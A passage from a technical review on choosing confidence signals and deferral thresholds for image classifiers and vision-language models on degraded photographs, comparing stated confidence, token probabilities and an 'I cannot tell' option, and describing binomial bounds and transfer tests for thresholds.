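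Adding a likelihood ratio to the margin is worth trying when the builder has the training images, with at least tens of labelled examples per class. Distance alone is a poor choice for deferral. An ensemble makes sense when there is enough compute for several runs per image, but the evidence above for its better ranking comes from clean images, so the builder has to confirm it on degraded ones.

The choice of signal matters most when the error limit is strict, as EVA's results at low coverage show, and at severities where the classifier still gets many images right. At severity 5, ResNet-50 was right on only 26.5% of the images. Even with a perfect ranking, it could answer at most 33% of them at the clean accuracy of 80.8%, and at chance accuracy no signal helps. It is unclear from the published scores whether the choice matters more for blur, noise or JPEG compression, because all three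 ImageNet-C tests combine the corruption types. In the shop example, the builder would compare the signals separately on defocus blur, underexposure and JPEG compression, and prefer one that does reasonably well on all three to one that has the best average but fails on the blur that customers' phones produce every day.

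## Choosing a confidence signal for a vision-language model

An image classifier scores every label it can give, but a vision-language model writes its answer as text, so the builder has to choose a confidence signal. Researchers have tested three on degraded images: a number the model writes when asked for its confidence, the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, and an extra answer option such as "I cannot tell". Most of the evidence is from 2026 and from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and some studies used only about 100 photographs per condition.

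### How to read out the three signals

To measure stated confidence, researchers prompt the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and a program extracts the number and divides it by 100. This works even with models available only through a company's interface. However, the reply may not contain a number. Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs each with SmolVLM, a small open model, and got one usable number in 15 attempts. The other replies were bare answers such as "Takoyaki." Ortiz defers whenever the reply cannot be parsed or lacks an answer or a number.

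Internal confidence comes from the way the model writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ferdous averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability the model gave to the t-th token it wrote. The average should leave out a line such as "Confidence: 85", because including it would mix the two signals.

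This average can hide uncertainty when answers have several tokens. When a model chooses between the names of four dishes, its uncertainty is mostly in the first token, because the rest of the name follows almost automatically. A two-token name with probabilities 0.6 and 1 scores 0.80. A five-token name with a first probability of 0.3 and four of 1 scores 0.86, although the choice was less certain. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.77 and 0.79 here, so the less certain answer still scores higher.

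Lettered options avoid the problem because the answer is a single token. Fauzan and Surya take the probabilities of the option letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the largest as the confidence. For example, if A to D have probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, the confidence is 0.45 / 0.80, or 0.56.

The model should also answer without reasoning first. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, six of the eight models with available probabilities had confidence at or near 100% at every level of corruption. This is likely because the answer already appears in the reasoning, so the final token only repeats it.

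The third signal is an extra answer option, such as "E. I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The system defers if the model gives this option the highest probability. This gives a decision instead of a score, so there is no threshold to adjust, but the probability of E could also be used as a score.

### Early tests on closed models

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested stated confidence on GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all of which newer models have since replaced. They corrupted the images at five levels of severity and asked for a confidence percentage with each question. Most of the percentages were between 80% and 100%. When noise made the models less accurate, their confidence fell too little or not at all. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision answered "Tag on ear" with 95% confidence on the clean photograph. At the second noise level, it answered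 that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

Calibration error rose with severity, most clearly on the 29 hard questions. But Borszukovszki and colleagues did not report how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, so a threshold might still have separated some of them.

GPT-4 Vision refused to answer more often than the other models on heavily blurred pictures and had the lowest calibration error on them. The scoring partly explains the low error, because Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals from both accuracy and calibration. Excluding them is fair for a deferral rule, since a refusal can send the case to a person, but only if the test also reports how many images remain. The models refused much less often when asked to count things. In 208 attempts each at hard counting questions, GPT-4 Vision refused nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never, although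 their "95% confidence intervals" usually contained the right number less than a quarter of the time.

### Stated and internal confidence on the same answers

The providers of these closed models did not give access to token probabilities, so Ferdous used two open models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, to compare both signals on the same answers. Each model chose from four options to name the dish in each of 100 photographs, both on clean images and under six phone-style corruptions at three severities.

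Qwen2-VL-2B's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table gives the error-detection AUROC of both signals in the eight conditions with at least five wrong answers. In the other 11, the AUROC depends on at most two wrong answers, as in the one-error case described earlier.

| Condition | Wrong answers in about 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
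| Glare, level 2 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Glare, level 3 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| JPEG, level 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Lower resolution, level 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Lower resolution, level 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, level 2 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, level 3 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence ranked the answers better than stated confidence in seven of the eight conditions. The exception was the darkest condition, which had more than half of the study's roughly 143 wrong answers. There the two signals were about equally poor, with 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.80 for stated confidence and 0.48 to 0.75 for internal confidence.

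The abstract gives a more favourable picture than the appendix. It reports an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 for Qwen2-VL-2B's internal confidence, but the appendix table also includes 0.82 and 0.85 under glare and 0.62 in the darkest condition. The abstract reports 0.39 to 0.75 for stated confidence, but the table goes up to 1.00. The highest values come from conditions with only one or two errors, so they are weak evidence for stated confidence, but the abstract's range is still wrong. For SmolVLM's internal confidence, the abstract gives a maximum of 0.92 and the table gives 0.96.

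Ferdous concludes that the advantage of internal confidence carries over to SmolVLM in a weaker form. But the study could not compare internal with stated confidence on SmolVLM, because the model hardly ever stated a number. SmolVLM's internal confidence was also weakest in the darkest condition, which had the most errors. Its AUROC there was 0.54, with 58 wrong answers, compared with 0.67 under the strongest glare, with 26. A builder should not assume that internal confidence will work on a new model because it worked on Qwen2-VL-2B.

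### Larger models and 4-bit weights

When memory is limited, a builder may have to choose between a small model and a compressed larger one. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous compared three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, using the same kinds of image damage as before. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions.

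| Measure | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a usable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The 7B model always stated its confidence as a number, but that number was still a poor signal. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.60 or lower in eight conditions, including all three levels of low light, while the AUROC of internal confidence was at least 0.89 in every condition where it could be calculated. Based on these results, Ferdous recommends using internal confidence rather than stated confidence, and a larger model with 4-bit weights rather than a smaller one with 16-bit weights.

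Quantizing the 2B model reduced its accuracy only slightly but lowered its internal AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80. Ferdous attributes this drop to damage to the model's probabilities, but part of it could come from the format of the replies. The 4-bit model often left out the requested "Answer:" and began with the name of the dish. In such a reply, the first token of the name shares probability with the word "Answer", so its probability can be low even when the model ranks that dish far above the others. Averaging over these replies and correctly formatted ones then mixes two scales. Using lettered options and a fixed start to the reply, as in the fog study, would test whether quantization itself damages the probabilities.

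The evidence for scale also comes from only one family of models, and a high internal AUROC in Qwen2-VL doesn't guarantee a high one even in its successor. *Edge Reliability Gap* found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a nearly constant internal confidence of about 0.999 on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The order of such values may still be useful, but a threshold has to be set to the fourth decimal place.

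### Two accuracies for the same dark photographs

The two Ferdous studies report very different accuracies in the darkest condition. Both multiply brightness by 0.15, add Gaussian noise and test Qwen2-VL-2B with 16-bit weights. The two-model study reports 22% accuracy, about what guessing would give, and *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports 60%. With 100 photographs in each study, the gap is about six standard errors, which is too large to plausibly result from chance in choosing the photographs.

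The two studies' descriptions match in most respects. Both draw 100 photographs from the Food101 test set with random seed 0 and pick three wrong options at random from the other 100 dishes. They use the same prompt, which includes a worked example ("Answer: pizza", "Confidence: 85"), and take the most probable token at each step.

They differ in how they describe the scoring. In the two-model study, a program extracted whatever followed "Answer:". *Bigger or Cheaper?* also scores a bare reply such as "Beignets" and warns that requiring the answer field would make a model look less accurate than it is. If the program in the two-model study marked bare replies wrong, that could explain an accuracy that is too low. Three of the published figures suggest that this is not the whole explanation:

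- **There were too few bare replies.** Going from 22% to 60% takes 38 more right answers. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, 99% of this model's replies contained a confidence number. After allowing for rounding, at most 28 of its 1,900 replies lacked one, even if all of them came from the darkest condition.
- **Replies with a number were also mostly wrong.** In the two-model study, mean stated confidence in the dark was 0.87 and its calibration error was 0.65. That puts accuracy at about 22% among the replies that stated a confidence, and bare replies don't state one.
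- **Accuracy fell elsewhere.** More generous scoring can only raise accuracy. But in the other 18 conditions, average accuracy was 96.4% in the two-model study and 92.1% in *Bigger or Cheaper?*.

The first point assumes that the model followed the format about equally well in both runs, and the second assumes that Ferdous excluded replies without a number from the calibration error. If both assumptions hold, something else must also have changed. It could be the wrong options, because neither paper lists them and the same seed gives the same options only if the program draws them in the same order. It could also be the noise, because neither paper gives its strength, and stronger noise could hide a dish that is still visible in a darkened photograph. *Bigger or Cheaper?* does not mention the earlier result. Ferdous has released the individual answers from both studies, so comparing them photograph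 by photograph could show what changed.

Until someone does this, the size of the 2B model's accuracy loss in the dark is uncertain. The claim that internal confidence fails in the dark is also narrower than it appears, because no confidence signal can pick out lucky guesses, so an AUROC of 0.62 at 22% accuracy is no surprise. The more serious problem in the two-model study was that mean internal confidence fell by only 0.057 while accuracy fell by 77 points. The averaging formula could account for part of this, because a four-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.25 still scores 0.81 if the other three have probabilities near 1.

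Internal confidence remained useful when models kept some of their accuracy on dark photographs. The 7B model was right on 80% of the darkest ones, and its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.89, with a 95% interval whose lower end was 0.80. The 4-bit 2B model was right on 59% overall, but on 88% of those where its internal confidence was above a threshold set on clean photographs. *Bigger or Cheaper?* does not give the AUROC of the 16-bit 2B model for this condition, so the earlier result for that model cannot be checked against the paper's main figures. The finding that holds up best is that stated confidence fails, since even in the 7B model it had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.56 at all three levels of low light.

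### How confidence changes in fog

The fog study by Fauzan and Surya is the best of these tests for tracking a signal as accuracy falls to chance, because it uses up to 1,000 photographs per condition, single-token answers, and degradation strong enough to hide the object completely. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B when it had to name an object from four options. The last two columns give the share of questions on which it selected an added option to abstain, with one column for each wording of that option.

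| Visibility | Accuracy | Mean internal confidence | Mean stated confidence | "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 94% | 66% |
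| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

Internal confidence still ranked the answers well in moderate fog. Fauzan and Surya report its AUROC for three models, Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B. It was between 0.94 and 0.98 at 62.5 metres, and between 0.83 and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, where the models answered 67% to 74% of the questions correctly. At 1.95 metres it was between 0.51 and 0.54, close to chance.

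The level of confidence was a bigger problem. Fauzan and Surya pooled the answers at visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, including an underwater version of the test that imitates how clear water absorbs red light more than blue. Among answers with an internal confidence of at least 0.9, only 45% were right for Qwen3-VL-2B, 50% for InternVL3.5-2B and 46% for Gemma-4-E2B. With that threshold for deferral, the models would have answered about 51%, 21% and 45% of these questions, respectively, and got roughly half of those answers wrong. These answers were single tokens, which leave nothing to average, so the formula used by Ferdous cannot be the only reason confidence stays high.

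To compare signals, Fauzan and Surya define a blind-spot width:

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clean value to chance. V_aware is the visibility at which the signal has moved halfway to its own end point, which is chance level for confidence and 100% for abstention. A positive W means that the signal reaches its halfway point in thicker fog than accuracy does. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy reached its halfway point at 12.4 metres. Internal confidence was still above its halfway point of about 0.62 at 1.95 metres, less than a sixth of that visibility, so W is at least log₁₀(12.4 / 1.95), or 0.80. The lower bounds for the other three confident models range from 0.79 to 0.86.

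The result depends heavily on the end point chosen for confidence. Given a plain grey picture, Qwen3-VL-2B still had a mean internal confidence of 0.82, so the wording or order of the options must have led it to favour particular answers. Fog should not be expected to lower confidence much below that value. If the end point is 0.82 instead of 0.25, the halfway value is 0.91, which the model reached at about 16 metres, before accuracy reached its halfway point. By the same calculation, the internal confidence of the other three confident models reached its halfway point together with accuracy or slightly before it.

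Internal confidence in these models therefore changes with fog, but only within a narrow range near the top of the scale. A builder who assumes that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten will accept far too many wrong ones. A higher threshold might work better, and testing the model on blank images shows how high its confidence can be when there is nothing to see.

Stated confidence had no such pattern in the 2B models. Fauzan and Surya also tried two other ways of asking for it on 300 images. One added an instruction to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. With that instruction, average stated confidence at 1.95 metres rose from 0.90 to 0.96 for Qwen3-VL-2B and fell from 0.94 to 0.90 for InternVL3.5-2B.

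By contrast, the mean stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest of the five models, fell from 0.95 on clean images to 0.61 in the thickest fog, while its internal confidence fell only to 0.84. Ferdous found the opposite when moving from 2B to 7B in the older Qwen2-VL family. One result is a mean confidence level and the other an AUROC, and Qwen3-VL-4B ran on only 400 images, but the preference for internal confidence does not hold for all models.

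### What makes a model choose "I cannot tell"

In most of these models, the explicit option tracked the loss of accuracy better than either kind of confidence did. The next table compares all five models at a visibility of 7.8 metres, again for naming an object.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean internal confidence | Mean stated confidence | "I cannot tell…" on clean images | "I cannot tell…" at 7.8 m | "I don't know" at 7.8 m |
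|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1% | 85% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 2% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 4% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 3% | 95% | 88% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 0.39 | none | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Four models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 1% to 4% of clean images and 85% to 97% of images at 7.8 metres. Their blind-spot widths for this option were between −0.21 and −0.06, so abstention rose slightly before accuracy fell. SmolVLM2-2.2B chose the option on almost every clean photograph, so its abstentions are useless as a confidence signal.

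The option's wording mattered most for Qwen3-VL-2B, whose width rose from −0.06 to 0.18 with "I don't know". On underwater images, the model chose "I don't know" for at most 30% of the questions, even when its accuracy was at chance. It chose the option that mentions the unclear image for up to 70%. Gemma-4-E2B's results were almost identical with both wordings. A builder therefore has to test the exact wording on the model that will be used, and retest when either changes.

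The type of question mattered even more. On the same study's yes-or-no questions, the four models that had used the option sensibly almost stopped using it. At 7.8 metres they chose it on only 1–10% of questions, even though their accuracy had fallen to 51–55%. They answered "No" instead, with a mean internal confidence between 0.89 and 1.00. A default "No" is dangerous when the question is whether a part has a crack or a road is blocked. A builder could instead ask the model to choose between "cracked", "intact" and "cannot tell", and check that it chooses "cannot tell" on blank images.

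InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence also behaved differently on these yes-or-no questions, falling from 0.94 on clean images to 0.40 in the thickest fog. It had hardly changed when the model had to name the object. A signal that works for one form of question can therefore fail for another, even with the same model and photographs.

Abstention rates do not show which answers a model withholds. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B was wrong on 26% of the questions when it had to answer and abstained on 44% when it could, so it must have deferred some that it would have answered correctly. Fauzan and Surya do not report the accuracy of the remaining answers. We can estimate it only in the thickest fog, where the model still answered 7% of the questions. With nothing visible, about three quarters of those answers would be wrong, or some 5% of all images. The other three models abstained on practically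 everything.

### Evidence from more models and corruptions

The widest test of internal confidence, *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 open models, 19 corruptions and five severities. The researchers computed each model's probabilities over the answer options before and after corruption. On average, 23% of answers that were right on clean images became wrong.

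Their figures also show how confident the new wrong answers were. For each answer they take the distance between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 or 0. Let c₀ be the confidence on the clean image and c₁ the confidence on the corrupted one. When a right answer becomes wrong, this distance changes from 1 − c₀ to c₁, an increase of

c₁ − (1 − c₀) = c₀ + c₁ − 1

The average increase was 0.679. Since c₀ cannot be more than 1, the models' mean confidence in their new wrong answers was at least 0.68. Confidence in answers that stayed right fell by only 0.02 on average. These figures combine all models and severities, so a useful signal in one model could be masked by poor signals in others.

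The test also overstates how often corruption causes errors. Sui and colleagues selected 849 questions from 4,000, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers as the corruption grew stronger. They present the set as a way to study how models fail, and it should not be used to estimate how often models fail in practice.

Few tests of stronger models measure confidence while degrading only the images. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked for low, medium or high confidence while corrupting text, image and sound at once. Across four models, the share of wrong answers marked "high" rose from 17% to 32%. That makes the label less safe as damage increases, but we can't tell how much of the rise is due to the image damage. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on degraded scientific figures. Rotating the figures lowered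 the quality score of eight models' descriptions by an average of 19.4 points, while noise made almost no difference. A quality score doesn't show whether the models would have deferred on the figures they described badly.

### A separate model that scores the answers

If the provider hides token probabilities, a builder can train a second model to judge the answers. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) asks the answering model to return enlarged crops of the parts of the image it relied on. A smaller model then reads the question, the image, the reasoning, the crops and the answer. It scores whether the answer is right, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether they support the answer. The confidence is a weighted sum of these three scores.

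The researchers trained the scoring model on answers from one small open model, then used it unchanged on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. One of their five test sets was VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. With an error limit of 20%, the system could answer 11.7% of the VizWiz questions with o3 and 8.1% with Gemini-3-Pro. When a model that had not been trained for scoring rated the same answers from 0 to 100, the system could answer none of the questions within that limit with either model.

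This is an improvement, but from a very low starting point. The two models answered 46.9% and 43.6% of the VizWiz questions correctly, so a perfect ranking would have allowed 59% and 55% coverage. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in sharp, high-resolution photographs, Gemini-3-Pro could answer 95% of the questions with an error rate of at most 5%. The two benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their photographs, so this comparison does not measure the effect of blur or darkness, but it does show that good coverage on sharp photographs is a poor guide to coverage on the photographs people actually take.

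### Which signal held, and how far

Internal confidence has the best record for ranking answers while the model still gets most of them right. It still ranked answers well at 15.6 metres of fog in three models of about 2 billion parameters, with accuracy around 70%. In Qwen2-VL-2B it also did so under glare, blur, compression and loss of resolution, though each of those results rests on few errors. In the 4-bit Qwen2-VL-7B it ranked answers well even in the darkest condition. It was a weak signal in SmolVLM. In the models that were confident on clean images, confidence stayed too high for an ordinary threshold to trigger deferral once accuracy fell towards chance.

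In the fog study, the "I cannot tell" option covered that severe range for four of the five models, but only when they had to name an object. Stated confidence is a last resort for models of this size, except possibly Qwen3-VL-4B. These studies don't settle which signal to choose for the strongest current models, because none compares all three on graded image damage.

In the shop example, the builder can label the four products A to D, add "E. I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and read the probabilities of all five letters from a single run. The app defers if E has the highest probability, and otherwise applies a threshold to the highest of the other four probabilities. None of the studies tested this combination, and adding E may change which product the model picks. The builder should run the development images with and without E and compare coverage at the same error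 rate in each condition.

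## Setting a threshold and testing whether it holds on degraded images

After choosing a confidence signal, the builder has to decide how high the confidence must be before the system answers. If the builder sets this threshold using the same answers that were used to compare the signals, it will look safer than it is, because the choice partly reflects chance results in those answers. The builder has to allow for this, and then test the threshold on more degraded images.

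### A guarantee for clean images

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure that works with any confidence signal. The builder chooses a target for the selective risk and a small probability δ of missing it, and then follows these steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that played no part in its training, and sort them by confidence.
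2. Try the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the m images it accepts and the k wrong answers among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk from k and m.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. It is the risk b at which k or fewer wrong answers among m would have a probability of only δ:

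Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

For example, if a threshold accepts 400 images and 4 of the answers are wrong, the observed risk is 1%. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.3%.

That bound is valid for one threshold chosen beforehand. A search tries several thresholds, which raises the chance that a bad one looks good by luck. With 500 labelled images the search takes nine steps, so Geifman and El-Yaniv use δ/9 instead of δ at each step, which raises the bound in the example to 3.1%.

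The procedure was tested on clean photographs with δ = 0.001. On small photographs in ten classes, with a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. On ImageNet, with a target of 5%, ResNet-50 answered 48.8% and got 4.7% wrong. The error rate on new images stayed below the bound in every published result.

However, the proof assumes that each threshold was fixed before the search. After the first step, the search chooses thresholds using the errors on the same images, and dividing δ by the number of steps does not fully account for this. The procedure also returns the last threshold it tried even if the bound is above the target, so the builder has to check this.

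Fixing the list of candidate thresholds in advance closes the gap. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) took candidates from a separate set of images and applied a strict correction, dividing δ = 0.05 by 315, the number of combinations of signal, threshold and sample size in the study. With 1,000 labelled images and a target error rate of 5%, the best rule accepted 846 images and made 15 errors. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.0%, compared with about 2.7% if a single rule had been chosen beforehand. On 10,000 new clean images, the rule answered 84.8% and got 2.1% wrong.

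With the same signal (the entropy of the softmax outputs), the model could answer 80.6% of new images after calibration on only 500 labelled images, and 70.8% after calibration on 250. A signal based on distance to the training classes could not meet the target with either number. Small calibration sets make the target hard to meet because, at this level of correction, even a rule with no errors has to accept 171 images to prove a risk below 5%, which is more than two thirds of a 250-image set.

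A third, less conservative correction is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ, because the procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes. The first threshold must accept enough images to have a chance of passing (at least 59 for a 5% limit), so the builder should choose it using data not used for the tests.

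### Why corruption voids the guarantee

All these versions assume that the labelled images and the images in use are independent draws from the same distribution. The number of wrong answers, k, reflects the selective risk only on the kind of images that produced it, so if blur changes the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, k can't be used to estimate the new chance.

In the first section's example, a threshold of 0.9 accepted 880 clean images with 10 errors. If the builder had chosen that threshold beforehand, the 95% upper bound on its selective risk would be 1.9%. In case B, where confidence did not fall on degraded images, the same threshold had a selective risk of 29%. The two figures are consistent because the bound applies only to clean images. Testing more clean images would tighten the bound but would not show how the threshold performs on blurred ones.

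Gogulapati states this limit and ran no tests on corrupted images. Many studies that used corrupted images compared how signals rank answers but never set a threshold. Liang and colleagues, for example, leave open how to build the image set used to choose one. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) point out in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* that recalculating the bound requires correct labels, so a running system cannot simply update it. The builder therefore has to test the threshold on degraded images before deployment.

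### The transfer test

In a transfer test, the builder sets the threshold on clean images, freezes it, and applies it to every degraded condition. For each condition, the builder reports coverage, selective risk, and wrong answers per 100 inputs, which is 100 × coverage × selective risk. The last measures how many errors reach users, but it can fall simply because the system answers fewer inputs, so it doesn't replace the other two.

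In the Qwen2-VL study described in the previous section, Ferdous set a threshold on internal confidence so that each model answered 90% of the clean photographs. The table shows the published results for two models with 4-bit weights at the strongest levels of low light and glare. The last column adds the one-sided 95% upper bound on selective risk, calculated from the approximate counts behind the percentages.

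| Model | Condition | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 100 inputs | Upper bound on selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Clean | 90% | 2% | 2 | 6.8% |
| 2B | Low light | 48% | 12% | 6 | 23% |
| 2B | Glare | 65% | 18% | 12 | 28% |
| 7B | Clean | 90% | 0% | 0 | 3.3% |
| 7B | Low light | 39% | 0% | 0 | 7.4% |
| 7B | Glare | 44% | 0% | 0 | 6.6% |

The 2B model's threshold did not hold. Under strong glare, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 98% to 82%. Coverage also fell, from 90% to 65%, so the model did become less confident, but not enough to maintain its accuracy.

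The rule accepted none of the 7B model's errors in any degraded condition, and Ferdous concludes that the model's threshold transfers safely. But the threshold also reduced coverage. In strong low light, the model was right on about 80 of the 100 photographs, but the rule accepted only 39, so people would have had to check about half of the photographs that the model got right.

"No errors" is weaker evidence than it sounds when there are only 39 answers. With no errors among m answers, the binomial formula reduces to

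b = 1 − δ^(1/m)

For 39 answers without an error and δ = 0.05, b is 7.4%. A model with a true selective risk of 7.4% would still give 39 answers without an error one time in 20. Showing that the risk is below 1% would require 299 answers without an error. With no wrong answers in 100 inputs, the upper bound on wrong answers among all inputs is a little stronger, at 3.0 per 100.

The difference between the two models is better supported than the claim that the 7B model is safe. Under glare, the 2B model got 12 of 65 answers wrong, and the 7B model got none of 44 wrong. If the answers were independent and both models had the same risk of error, all 12 errors would come from the 2B model only about 0.1% of the time.

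Ferdous used the same 100 photographs to set the threshold and to test it. This probably did little to hide errors, because Ferdous chose the threshold for its coverage rather than its error rate. But that choice guarantees the 90% coverage on clean images, and the threshold depends on roughly the ten least confident photographs. On new clean images, coverage could easily be 3 percentage points higher or lower. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends measuring this variation by resampling the calibration images many times and recalculating the threshold each time. New photographs would be better still, because every row of the table depends on the same 100 pictures of food.

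### Pass, fail or not enough data

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, give the transfer test three possible outcomes. They calculate a lower and an upper bound on the error rate in the new condition, each with a 2.5% error probability. The threshold passes if the upper bound is within the limit and fails if the lower bound is above it. If the limit lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive.

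In the table above, with a limit of 5%, only the 7B model on clean images passes this test, and only the 2B model under glare fails it. The other four rows are undecided, and a builder should treat undecided conditions as untested. One of these is the 2B model in low light, which has an observed risk of 12% but narrowly avoids failing because it gave only 48 answers.

Patel and Jung developed the test for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, so their results are only indirect evidence about photographs. Their detectors draw boxes around cars, and the threshold rejects boxes for which the predictions of four separately trained networks differ or have low confidence. A documented search found no earlier study of LiDAR object detection that checked whether a threshold chosen in one condition met its limit in another.

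With a limit of 10%, thresholds chosen at close range failed at long range, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Each failure occurred in at least four of five random divisions of the data for at least one of the two uncertainty measures. Thresholds chosen at long range passed at close range, and those chosen in rain passed in clear weather. With a limit of 1%, the transferred thresholds that passed accepted at most 29% of the correct boxes, so Patel and Jung report the share of correct boxes accepted with every pass.

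The rain result also shows that a threshold can accept a larger share of wrong boxes even when the ranking is good. From clear weather to rain, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. But the share of all boxes that were wrong grew from 33% to 42%, and the share of accepted boxes that were wrong, averaged over scans, rose from 9% to 17%. Part of that second rise came from how the wrong boxes were spread over the scans. The rest fits the arithmetic in the first section, since a larger share of all boxes was wrong in rain.

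These failures depend on counting every scan as an independent observation. Scans taken half a second apart show almost the same cars, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each continuous recording as one observation. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were then decisive, all of them passes at the 10% limit, so no threshold could be shown to fail. Similarly, ten photographs of one product, or a burst from one phone, provide less evidence than the same number of independent photographs.

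### How the mix of images changes the risk

People using the system send a mixture of clean and degraded images. If a share π_c of the images is in condition c,

overall selective risk = Σ π_c × coverage_c × risk_c / Σ π_c × coverage_c

Suppose 30% of the images have strong glare and the rest are clean. The 2B model then answers 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 65% = 82.5% of all images. Wrong answers make up 0.7 × 90% × 2% + 0.3 × 65% × 18% = 4.8% of all images, so the selective risk is 4.8 / 82.5, about 5.8%. Using the error counts in the table instead of the rounded percentages gives 6.1%.

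Averaging the two risks would give 6.8%, which is too high because the system answers fewer of the images with glare. If the measured values are accurate, the formula also shows that the 2B model's risk exceeds a 5% limit once about 22% of the images have strong glare, and a 3% limit once about 7% do. A shop that moves its counter next to a window could pass either point without changing the model or the threshold.

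The overall risk is an average of the risks in the separate conditions, so it can never be higher than the worst of them. A threshold that meets the limit in every condition therefore meets it for any mixture of those conditions.

### Ways to set a threshold for degraded images

If a threshold set on clean images fails the transfer test, the builder can change either the calibration images or the method. Both options replace the assumption that all images are clean with a different assumption.

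| Approach | Main assumption | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on mixed corruptions | images in use have the same mixture of damage | average risk over the mixture |
| One threshold per condition | the system can recognize the condition | risk in each condition |
| One threshold that passes in every condition | damage in use is among the kinds tested | risk in each condition and in any mixture |
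| Importance weighting | calibration set contains similar images, and their relative frequency is known | average risk over the new mixture |
| Conformal prediction | calibration images and new images are interchangeable | correct label is in a set of labels, on average |

**Mixed corruptions.** The builder degrades the calibration images in the proportions expected in use, then runs the usual procedure. The guarantee then applies only to the mixture as a whole, so the risk under one condition can be much higher. If 30% of the images had glare, then at the 2B model's coverage the overall risk could be exactly 5% while almost 15% of the answers on images with glare were wrong. Customers who stand by the window would get most of the errors. The proportions are also usually a guess before the system has been in use.

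**A separate threshold for each condition** works well when confidence still ranks predictions as it did before but its level has shifted, as in case B. Patel and Jung saw a similar pattern when they applied one detector's threshold to another detector trained on a different dataset. Uncertainty values were lower on the second dataset, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes, compared with 8% on the first. But AUROC was higher on the second dataset, so a new threshold could make use of the better separation.

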